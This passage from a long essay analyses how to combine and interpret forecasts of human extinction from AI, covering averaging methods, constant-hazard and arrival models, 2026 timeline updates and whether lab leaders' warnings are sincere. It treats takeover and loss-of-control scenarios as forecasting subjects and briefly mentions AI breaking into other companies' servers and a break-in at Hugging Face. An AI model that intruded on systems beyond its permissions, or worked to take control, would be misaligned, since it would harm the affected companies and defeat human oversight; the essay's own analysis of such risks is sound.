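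A third method averages the odds. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so the five forecasts have odds of about 0.001, 0.053, 0.111, 0.333 and 1. The geometric mean of five numbers is the fifth root of their product, which here is about 0.072. Turning that back into a probability gives

0.072 / (1 + 0.072) = 6.7%.

The mean of the same forecasts is nearly three times this figure. As in the surveys, high answers pull up the mean but not the median, and here the 50% forecast contributes 10 of the mean's 18 percentage points. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so a very low forecast pulls it down a long way. Changing one forecast at a time shows how differently these averages respond.

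| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 18.0% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 18.0% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 26.0% | 10% | 10.1% |

A single forecast of exactly 0% would bring the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other four said.

The right way to combine the forecasts depends on what they represent. If one of the five forecasters has the correct picture of AI, and an outsider thinks each is equally likely to be that person, her own probability should be the mean, 18.0%. The geometric mean suits forecasters whose errors are proportional, such as being three times too high or too low. It also responds sensibly to new evidence, because evidence that doubles everyone's odds doubles the pooled odds. But it is very sensitive to the difference between 0.1% and one in a million, which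 few people can judge. Asking the public for odds instead of percentages changed their answers almost a millionfold.

Pooling forecasts has a good record on ordinary questions. On the first 38 tournament questions to be resolved, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. Individuals did no better than assuming nothing would change. The median did slightly better than that, but no better than extending the current trend. Nobody knows whether pooling improves extinction forecasts as much.

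**Shared sources.** Averaging helps because one person's mistakes tend to offset another's, and this works less well if they all learned from the same people. If five forecasters are equally reliable and r is the correlation between their errors, they are worth

5 / (1 + 4r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5 that is about 1.7. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, since at that correlation even a million of them are worth no more than two.

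Suppose the forecasters at 10%, 25% and 50% all based their views on the same essays. An outsider might count them as one forecaster at their average of 28.3%, which would leave three forecasts with a mean of 11.1%. If instead the two lowest forecasters had relied on the same history of slow change, counting them as one would raise the mean to 21.9%. Shared sources can therefore bias a pooled mean in either direction.

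Hinton's range already includes the opinions of everyone he knows. Elon Musk said in 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton, and Hinton later told an interviewer that he was in "the unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk. Averaging their numbers would count much the same opinion twice. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar dependence in both of their groups, where one of the most informative questions was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds.

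Forecasts can't be meaningfully pooled when they are for different events. The same five numbers could be one person's consistent estimates of the chances of extinction by 2030 (0.1%), extinction by 2100 (5%), extinction at any time (10%), extinction or permanent disempowerment (25%), and serious lasting harm of any kind (50%). Their mean would still be 18.0%, but it wouldn't be the probability of any event, and the differences between the numbers wouldn't reflect any disagreement.

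Published lists of p(doom) make this mistake easy. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, does at least carry a warning that definitions, conditions and periods vary. The page that quotes Hinton's 50% also quotes about 20% from Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, but her interviewer had asked how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, but he was talking about the year after AI reaches something like human level. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% over an unlimited period. No formula can combine these estimates, and someone would have to ask all three people the same question to get numbers that could be combined.

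### Low confidence in the numbers, and what it leaves

Wide disagreement is a reason to distrust every precise figure, including a pooled one. In the institute's study, the median concerned participant put the risk at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%, so if either figure is about right, the other is wrong by a factor of about 170. Ezra Karger, who helped to run both studies, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the experts and the accurate forecasters "might both be wrong".

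Someone who thinks the sceptics are probably right should still not treat the risk as negligible. If she gives their figure of 0.12% a 90% chance of being right, and the concerned group's 20% a 10% chance, she should put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 2.1%. To get below 0.5%, she must be about 98% sure that the sceptics are right. That is a lot of confidence, given that eight weeks of work by capable people could not settle the argument.

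The calculation works only because the concerned group deserves some weight. Its members knew the subject well, and several had strong public records on short-run forecasts. If eleven people without those qualifications gave an alien invasion a 20% chance, nobody else would need to put it at even 2%.

The sceptics didn't treat their own numbers as negligible either. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". In the larger tournament, the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. The superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% but still gave AI the largest share of both.

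## How the time horizon changes the number

A forecast of extinction within ten years can't be compared directly with a forecast of extinction by 2100, even if both speakers mean the death of every human being. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how the danger varies from year to year, and the simplest is that it stays constant.

### The same risk every year

The hazard rate, written h, is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If h never changes, humanity survives one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h)², and T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The probability of extinction within T years is therefore

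P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

For a 10% risk over ten years, (1 − h)^10 must equal 0.90, so h is about 1.05% a year. At that rate, the risk is 4.4% over the roughly 4.3 years from September 2026 to the end of 2030, and about 54% by the end of 2100. The table applies the same calculation to two other forecasts, also starting in September 2026.

| Forecast | Risk per year | By the end of 2030 | Within ten years | By the end of 2100 |
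|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 4.4% | 10% | 54% |
| 10% by the end of 2030 | 2.4% | 10% | 22% | 84% |
| 25% by the end of 2100 | 0.39% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25% |

Newspapers that moved the deadline in Hubinger's forecast to 2030 more than doubled the yearly risk it implies. At a constant yearly rate, a 25% risk by 2100 means a risk of under 4% in the first ten years, which is lower than 10% within a decade.

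People are bad at converting a yearly risk into a risk over a longer period. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Some forecasters add up the hundred years and conclude that war is certain, while others average them and answer 1%. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates. Someone who says 10% for the decade and 12% for the century may not have worked out the cumulative risk.

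She may also have a good reason, because few forecasters think the yearly risk is constant. In September 2026, for example, Christiano gave 4% for one year and 15% for three. A steady 4% a year would come to 11.5% over three years, so his forecast implies an average of nearly 6% a year in the second and third years.

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction also look nothing like a constant yearly rate. The AI experts' medians work out at about 0.0025% a year up to 2030, 0.05% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.04% a year for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' yearly rate kept rising, and after 2050 it was almost five times the rate for 2030 to 2050. Because these are group medians, they may not match any one participant's view.

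### Risk that waits for superintelligence

Most forecasters expect the danger to come with superintelligence. Until somebody builds it, they think the yearly risk of extinction is very small. It then jumps, and if people survive the first years it may fall again, since by then they have either aligned the system or found some way to live with it. A better model for such a forecaster is the product behind Hubinger's estimate, written for any date T:

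P(catastrophe by T) = P(arrival by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given arrival by T).

Suppose two people both think that if superintelligence arrives by 2036, there is a 20% chance it will cause a catastrophe by then. One thinks there is an 80% chance it will arrive by then, and the other thinks there is a 25% chance. Their forecasts of a catastrophe from superintelligence by 2036 are therefore 16% and 5%. The first forecast is about three times the second only because they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, even though they agree about how dangerous it would be.

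Two people can also give the same forecast for the near term and very different ones for the long term. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the risk by 2036 at 10%. Ana thinks superintelligence is 80% likely to arrive by then and 12.5% likely to end in catastrophe if it does. Ben thinks it is only 20% likely to arrive by then but 50% likely to end in catastrophe if it does. Both think it is nearly certain to arrive by 2100, so for that date Ana's forecast is about 12.5% and Ben's is about 50%. Their 2036 forecasts would move to about the same figures if a company announced tomorrow that it had built superintelligence.

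Assuming a constant hazard would convert both forecasts to 54% by 2100, which is far too high for Ana and slightly too high for Ben. The assumption works no better for shorter periods. Someone with a 10% forecast who expects superintelligence in 2028 might place eight of those ten percentage points before 2031, while someone who expects it in 2033 might place almost none there. So the 4.4% in the table is not an estimate of what Hubinger believes about 2030.

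The arrival model also requires a clear definition of what has to happen by the deadline. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, among them an AI system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and the moment when every one of us is "actually and physically dead". These could be years apart. If AI gained irreversible control in 2035 and the last person died in 2038, a forecast of extinction by 2036 would be wrong, even though the event that made extinction inevitable happened before the deadline. A forecaster who expects extinction to come years after loss of control should therefore give it a lower ten-year probability.

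### The updates of November 2026

If the arrival date matters this much, a forecaster can raise her ten-year estimate without believing AI is any more dangerous than she did before. In November 2026, several groups moved their arrival dates much earlier after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. The first is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before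 2029.

Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its contributors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave AI that beats top experts a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They took METR's findings to mean that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

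*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. To see how such a change affects a risk figure, suppose that each date is the year by which arrival is 50% likely and, for simplicity, that the yearly chance of arrival is constant from the end of 2026. Suppose also that superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and does so quickly if at all.

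| Even odds of arrival by the end of | Risk by the end of 2028 | Risk by the end of 2036 | Risk at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 10% | 19% | 20% |

The two-year risk doubles, the ten-year risk rises by about a quarter, and the risk at any time doesn't change. Someone who already expected superintelligence well before 2036 can't raise her ten-year figure much. The same evidence could make a large difference for someone like Ben, who gave its arrival only a 20% chance. If he raised that to 50%, his overall figure would rise from 10% to 25%.

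The 20% conditional risk would probably change too. An earlier arrival leaves less time for alignment research, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If the conditional risk rose to 30%, the ten-year figure in the bottom row would be about 29%. But they estimated their dates assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a forecaster who thinks governments or companies may well slow down would need to adjust the dates before using them.

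Hubinger gave his estimate two months before METR's report, but it may already have reflected much of what the report made public. METR was studying his employer, and he had written in September that self-improvement was happening faster than expected. The report may therefore not have led him to raise his estimate.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the new dates. He argues that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which doesn't show that automated researchers will soon produce superintelligence. A shortage of data from other fields might hold them up, for example. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up.

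Tadepalli's objection in effect splits the arrival probability into two factors. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance to fully automated AI research by 2036, and a 40% chance to that research then leading to superintelligence in time. METR's report might raise the first to 90% and leave the second unchanged. Her probability of arrival would rise from 20% to 36%, and with a 20% conditional risk, her overall figure would rise from 4% to about 7%. So his objection limits the increase but doesn't remove it for someone who had doubted that AI could do the research.

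Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and called losing control of the future that year realistic but unlikely. He also warned that when progress is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can shift the arrival date by a lot. Forecasts for the next one to three years, such as Christiano's, are especially sensitive to this, because a two-year error in the arrival date could make a one-year forecast badly wrong while barely affecting a ten-year one.

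### Old forecasts that can now be scored

Nobody can check a forecast for 2036 yet, but researchers have checked some older long-range forecasts on other subjects. Tetlock's best-known project, *Expert Political Judgment*, ran for almost twenty years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that participants rated three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

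Specialists struggled to beat either experts from other fields or a simple projection from past rates. Accuracy also fell as events became more distant. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the project's main forecasts covered five years at most, so it contained no data on whether forecasting beyond three to five years is futile, although people often cite it as proof that it is.

A smaller exercise alongside it looked further ahead. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022, when all these periods had ended, specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage in short-range forecasts.

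This is encouraging for long-range forecasting in general, but gives only modest support to forecasts of extinction. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects on which change occurred at a rate of between 5% and 25% over 25 years. AI, by contrast, is moving fast, and extinction has no past rate. They also admit that their samples were small, their measure of expertise was crude and the forecasters had little time to think.

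In a more relevant check, they recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single rare event could therefore have overturned the verdict on who forecast well, even after 25 years of apparently solid evidence. Anyone judging AI forecasters in 2036 will face the same problem.

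In 1997, the same group of forecasters also gave probabilities of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years. Those forecasts are probably the closest parallel to a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100, but the final results won't be available until 2097.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on the first 38 questions and beliefs about extinction. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because the questions were few and many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that kept to their trend. A forecaster who always expects little to change would do well on such questions and would also give extinction a very low probability, whether or not she knew anything about AI.

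More of the tournament's questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The outcome will be a useful test of who understood the speed of AI progress, but people could agree on that question and still disagree about extinction.

### What a good record on AI progress is worth

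Forecasters have a longer record of predicting AI progress than AI's dangers, and most have expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

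Even recent forecasts have gone out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that began on 20 April, asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR's benchmark. The figure was an hour and a half at the time. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

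The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed their scenario predicted. They later revised that figure to about 75%. By November 2026, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

The dates are easy to misread because some are a forecaster's most likely single year and others are her median, the year by which she gives even odds. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has since been updated with a note that 2027 had been the team's most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027,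 but her median is 2030. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that press reports had confused the two kinds of date, and that four newspapers had presented Eli Lifland's forecast as Kokotajlo's. Anyone who puts a date into the arrival model has to know which kind it is.

A good record of predicting AI progress is a reason to trust someone's estimate of when powerful AI will arrive. Company leaders also have what 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the best visibility into the next generation of AI, because they see models before anyone else. Their record should worry people who think extinction is unlikely because they expect slow progress. Someone who gave superintelligence by 2036 a 40% chance might reasonably raise that to 80% after comparing her past forecasts with the leaders'.

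The record offers no comparable evidence about what happens after superintelligence arrives. Predicting when a model will be able to do a day's programming takes different skills from predicting whether a superintelligence will have dangerous motives or whether governments will respond in time. If she thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone, adopting Amodei's view of the speed raises her overall figure from 2% to 4%, but she has no reason yet to adopt his view of the danger too.

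A forecaster's record on benchmarks isn't even a complete guide to when advanced AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but that someone could expect it later for reasons other than slow benchmark progress. They might think, as Tadepalli does, that the tests don't measure the hardest steps. Such a person could predict benchmark scores very accurately and still disagree sharply with Kokotajlo about when superintelligence will arrive.

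### Six ways of talking about time

Lab staff rarely give both factors of the arrival model, and many give no probability at all. Their statements fall into six rough kinds.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the listener still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A number with a date | Hubinger's forecast for the next decade | How likely is superintelligence by then, and how dangerous would it be? |
| A number without a date | Amodei's 10–25% | How much of that risk falls in the next ten years? |
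| "Could", with a date | Coxon on the end of the decade | How likely is it? |
| "In the next few years" | Marks on extinction or similar outcomes | How many years, and how likely? |
| A date for AI's abilities only | Altman on 2030 | What is the risk once AI has those abilities? |
| Confidence about present models | Hubinger's follow-up post | What about the next ones? |

When one person gives both a dated and an undated probability for the same event, the undated one must be at least as high. If her undated figure is 25%, her figure for any particular decade can be no higher. Her figure for the next decade may be close to 25% if she expects superintelligence within a few years, but it is under 4% if she thinks the danger is constant until 2100 and then ends.

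"Could" is the easiest wording to mistake for a forecast, because a date next to it makes it sound precise. The headline of *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (Charles, 2026) keeps Coxon's "could", but many readers will remember only the year. Humanity's survival past 2030 would not show that the claim was false, because extinction could have been possible without happening.

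The phrase "in the next few years" adds a second uncertainty, because it could mean three years or seven. If the hazard is constant and the risk is 10% over a decade, the risk is about 3% over three years and 7% over seven. Open Philanthropy found that this kind of imprecision makes many historical long-range forecasts hard to score, though it accepts that people can still learn something about what a speaker expects from an imprecise forecast.

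Altman's statement is only about when advanced AI will arrive. In late 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot, according to Fortune. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but they don't commit to a date. On their book's website, they write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that perhaps it will take another ten years, or perhaps a breakthrough "will come tomorrow". Multiplying Altman's confidence about 2030 by their confidence about extinction would give a high probability of extinction by 2030, but neither side has made that forecast. The "extraordinarily capable models" Altman had in mind also need not be superintelligent.

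Confidence about present models covers the shortest period. Someone who expects the yearly risk to start near zero and rise can truthfully say that today's models pose little risk and also put extinction within ten years at 10% or more, as Hubinger did. The reassurance applies only until the company releases a much more capable model. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, that release will come in about half the time.

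## Whether the warnings are sincere

An executive's forecast is a guide to what insiders think only if the executive believes it. In September, Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and many people replied that they were. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier lab, wrote that the groundwork for "this psy op" had taken a long time to prepare. In October, Scott Alexander answered the cynics with an essay arguing that all such theories are clearly false.

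### Five explanations

The simplest cynical theory is that the warnings are marketing. As Alexander describes it, customers are supposed to conclude that an AI clever enough to wipe out humanity can also handle their office work. Investors might similarly reason that anything powerful enough to end the world must be worth a lot of money.

A more popular theory is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules of their own industry to keep competitors out. As *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the supposed plan, public fear leads to regulation, the frontier labs influence it, and experimenting with new models becomes too expensive for anyone else. Musk was replying to the researcher Parker Thayer, who had found that accounts warning of extinction spread Coxon's thread in its crucial first minutes. Thayer wrote that the people behind these accounts belong to the same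 funding networks as the AI companies. Two of the funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also investors in Anthropic, though they say they invested to help steer it. One of Newport's readers added that rules would favour large companies because anyone with money can buy chips, but proving to a regulator that a model is safe takes a specialised legal department.

A third theory is distraction. Newspapers that fill their pages with extinction have less room for plagiarism and the water that data centres use.

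In both remaining explanations, the speakers mean what they say. They may have reached their view by weighing the evidence, or their salaries and colleagues may have biased them towards it without their noticing.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Marketing | Companies with AI to sell give the warnings, most loudly to customers and investors |
| Regulatory capture | The warnings are loudest in front of lawmakers, and the companies back rules that hurt small rivals most |
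| Distraction | Executives talk about extinction when someone asks about present harms |
| Sincere belief | The speakers said the same before they had companies, say it in private, and sometimes pay for saying it |
| Sincere belief shaped by interest or colleagues | The same as for sincere belief, but opinions settle where they suit the speaker or the group |

### Before there was anything to sell

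Dario Amodei was worried about superintelligence long before he had a company. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, he took part in a debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the danger, which fills a 62-page transcript. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglect safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate.

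That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes the *New Yorker*'s account of a presentation in which Hedley suggested that the labs might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley remembered that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down together is recognisably the same idea as Hedley's coalition.

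These statements predate Claude, so nobody can have made them to sell it. They show what Amodei believed then. He could in principle have stopped believing it while it became useful to say, but that seems unlikely, because he would have had to lose his fear during the years in which AI went from recognising pictures to breaking into other companies' servers.

The early evidence on Sam Altman is weaker. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, and he may already have been thinking about a company to deal with the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, that they told Altman and Musk before the launch that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and would probably increase the danger. The two founders had therefore heard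 the argument from people with no product to promote, though that doesn't prove they accepted it.

Alexander also points to experts outside the companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people, and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year and said he regretted his life's work. Nobody has tested Alexander's claim that outsiders are as worried as insiders. But he only needs to show that many people with nothing to sell share the fear, and the surveys support that. This makes an executive's fear easier to believe, since he could have come to it the same way they did.

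### The companies that stay quiet

If frightening people were a good way to sell AI, most companies that sell it would do so. In late 2024, Garrison Lovely checked this for Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* by reviewing what the heads of the largest technology companies had said. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and the AI boom had made them much richer. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years.

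Musk was the only current leader of a large technology company who said explicitly that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on television, called for regulation but did not answer the question.

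Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him and several Facebook researchers, and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg evidently thought the warnings were bad for business, since he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

The best reply is that different companies sell different things. A reader of Obsolete quoted a paper on the politics of open-source AI, which describes two companies with close ties to Microsoft lobbying in seemingly opposite directions. GitHub, which depends on open-source software, wanted regulators to leave it alone, while OpenAI argued that models above a certain level of ability should not be open. Anthropic might likewise gain from fear when Meta would not, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and a careful company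 is worth more if the product is dangerous.

This version of the marketing theory is much better than the general one, and the silence of Microsoft and Amazon doesn't count against it. But it explains only why Anthropic would warn people, not why Hinton does or why Amodei did in 2013. Interests also affect people who aren't worried. Huang sells chips to every lab and would lose a lot of money if governments slowed the labs down, so a reader who discounts Amodei's fear because of his shares should discount Huang's calm as well.

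### Congress heard about privacy

*If Anyone Builds It* compares Altman's 2015 post with his 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he didn't mention that machine intelligence might end humanity. He listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as possible concerns. This testimony fits poorly with both the distraction and capture theories. An executive trying to distract Congress from present harms would hardly have listed them, and one trying to scare Congress into protecting his company would have had reason to mention extinction.

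Lovely adds that in 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought a California bill that would have set the first binding AI safety rules in the United States. The governor vetoed it. A defender of the capture theory could answer that companies support regulation in general but oppose any specific law they haven't written themselves. Anthropic was milder than the others. It asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, so the episode is weaker evidence about the company that people now accuse most often.

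The events of September 2026 fit the capture theory poorly. Thayer found it suspicious that Coxon resigned so close to the introduction of radical AI legislation, and Bernie Sanders did respond by proposing to ban superintelligence. But it would be strange for Anthropic to want such a ban. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A ban on superintelligence would hurt the leading developers most, unlike rules that cost every developer a few million dollars, which would protect the leaders from small competitors.

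Calls for a coordinated slowdown are harder to judge, because the leading labs would keep their lead if every lab slowed down by the same amount. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic won't slow down alone and wants the measures to apply to the whole industry. A cartel would take that position, but so would a frightened company that thought a careless rival would take its place.

### As the money grew

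Lovely noticed in 2024 that the founders' warnings had softened as their companies became more valuable. In November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, Altman told an interviewer that he did not expect humanity to die out. His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, mentioned only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs. A month later Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to answer people who called him a doomer.

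The warnings became quieter as the companies needed more money, which suggests that investors and lawyers disliked them. Warnings meant to raise money should have become louder. Amodei described the temptation to say less about the risk in his January 2026 essay. Axios quotes him on the "literally trillions of dollars per year" that AI could earn, which gives leaders a reason to play down the risk and hide alarming test results. Lovely allows for a more innocent explanation, that the founders became less worried as they saw how AI was developing.

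The pattern reversed in 2026, when the warnings grew much louder while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is probably the best evidence for the marketing theory. But the break-in at Hugging Face and the acceleration that Amodei described in September happened in the same months. Someone promoting the company and someone who was afraid would both have spoken up then, so the timing can't show whether the warnings were sincere.

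### Behind closed doors

Reports mostly describe lab staff as more worried in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that they had discussed the subject "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". Coxon later said much the same about executives who speak more calmly to the press. Several people have told reporters that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, believes AI could kill everyone and regards efforts to prevent it as "sentimental nonsense".

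These accounts are second-hand, one of them is anonymous, and the people who gave them may have heard what they expected to hear. Still, the accounts agree more than one would expect if the fear were feigned for the public.

In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin alleges that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark talks about alignment in public, but that Anthropic tells government officials little more about existential risk than OpenAI's lobbyists do. He thinks the public statements attract idealistic recruits, as OpenAI's nonprofit structure once did. If he is right about the meetings, they count against the capture theory, according to which the companies want to scare officials.

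Another theory is that executives give the warnings to attract staff. The best AI researchers can work anywhere, and many of them are worried, so an executive who wants to hire them has a reason to sound worried too. This explains Anthropic's public statements better than the theory that the warnings are meant to win customers. But it works only if the researchers' own fear is real, so it casts doubt on the sincerity of the executives, not of people like Hubinger and Coxon.

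### Fear sells, and so does a good story

Nathan Lambert and Cal Newport both dislike the warnings, but neither thinks they are a trick. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Coxon was acting genuinely and that a substantial group at the labs holds similar views. He attributed the scale of the reaction to human nature, since fear is the simplest story, and to some planning. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked AI safety campaign groups, perhaps that morning, to spread the thread. Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, whether by coincidence or design.

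Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination, which is normal practice, and doubts that anyone expected it to go so far. Thayer's discovery about the first few minutes fits Lambert's account as well as Thayer's own. Both a fraud and a person who believes that everyone may die would have good reason to call a newspaper first, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from the planning about whether Coxon meant it.

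Newport goes further and accuses the companies of acting "outside market interest". He thinks they could drop their most dangerous agents at almost no cost, and guesses that they don't because of an ideology he calls technological salvation, following the writer Adam Becker. On this view, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic see superintelligence as something close to a god that will heal or destroy the world, and see themselves as its prophets.

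Lambert suggests how sincere people might go wrong. Many senior researchers bet on AI's progress earlier than almost anyone and have repeatedly been right. That record may make them too confident in their next prediction, that AI improving AI will lead to runaway progress. They also work among people who think the same.

One way to test the influence of colleagues is to see whether people become less afraid after they leave the lab, as they should if their colleagues caused the fear. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His case is a weak test, because he went on to start a nonprofit that warns about AI, where his colleagues presumably share his worries. Researchers who left for a bank or a university physics department would be a better test.

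Self-interest would probably push a lab employee towards a middling number. If she put the risk at 0%, there would be no need for a specially careful company, and at 90% she could hardly justify working for one that builds AI. A risk of 10% or 20% makes her job both important and defensible. Amodei and Hubinger give estimates in about that range, though they may sincerely believe them. Safety leaders who answered a survey in February gave a higher median, 25%, but their question also covered disempowerment and the period up to 2100.

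### What a sacrifice is worth

Words are cheap, so it makes sense to look for a costly signal, an act that people without the belief would be unlikely to pay for. How much such an act should move an outsider depends on its likelihood ratio. That is the probability that a believer would do it, divided by the probability that someone without the belief would. The rule for using it is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

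The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider thinks a researcher is equally likely to be a believer or a marketer, so the odds are 1 to 1. The researcher then gives a public warning, which 80% of believers and 40% of marketers would do. Because believers are twice as likely to give the warning, the odds that she is a believer become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If she instead gave up a fortune, which 5% of believers and 0.5% of marketers would do, the odds would become 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

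| Starting probability that she is a believer | After a warning (ratio 2) | After a sacrifice (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% |

Very few people in this example give up a fortune, whether or not they believe the warning. Doing so is still much better evidence of sincerity than the warning itself, as long as marketers do it even more rarely than believers. A researcher who has not given up a fortune has revealed very little, because 95% of believers haven't either.

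Multiplying the ratios for several people is valid only if they acted independently. If three employees with a ratio of 2 each are agreeing with one another in a single thread, their combined ratio is less than 2 × 2 × 2.

A sacrifice also doesn't show whether a belief is well-founded or mistaken. If Newport is right about the prophets, they would give up their money too. Someone who caught the belief from her colleagues may be about as likely to give up any given sum as someone who has good reasons for it.

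### Coxon's equity

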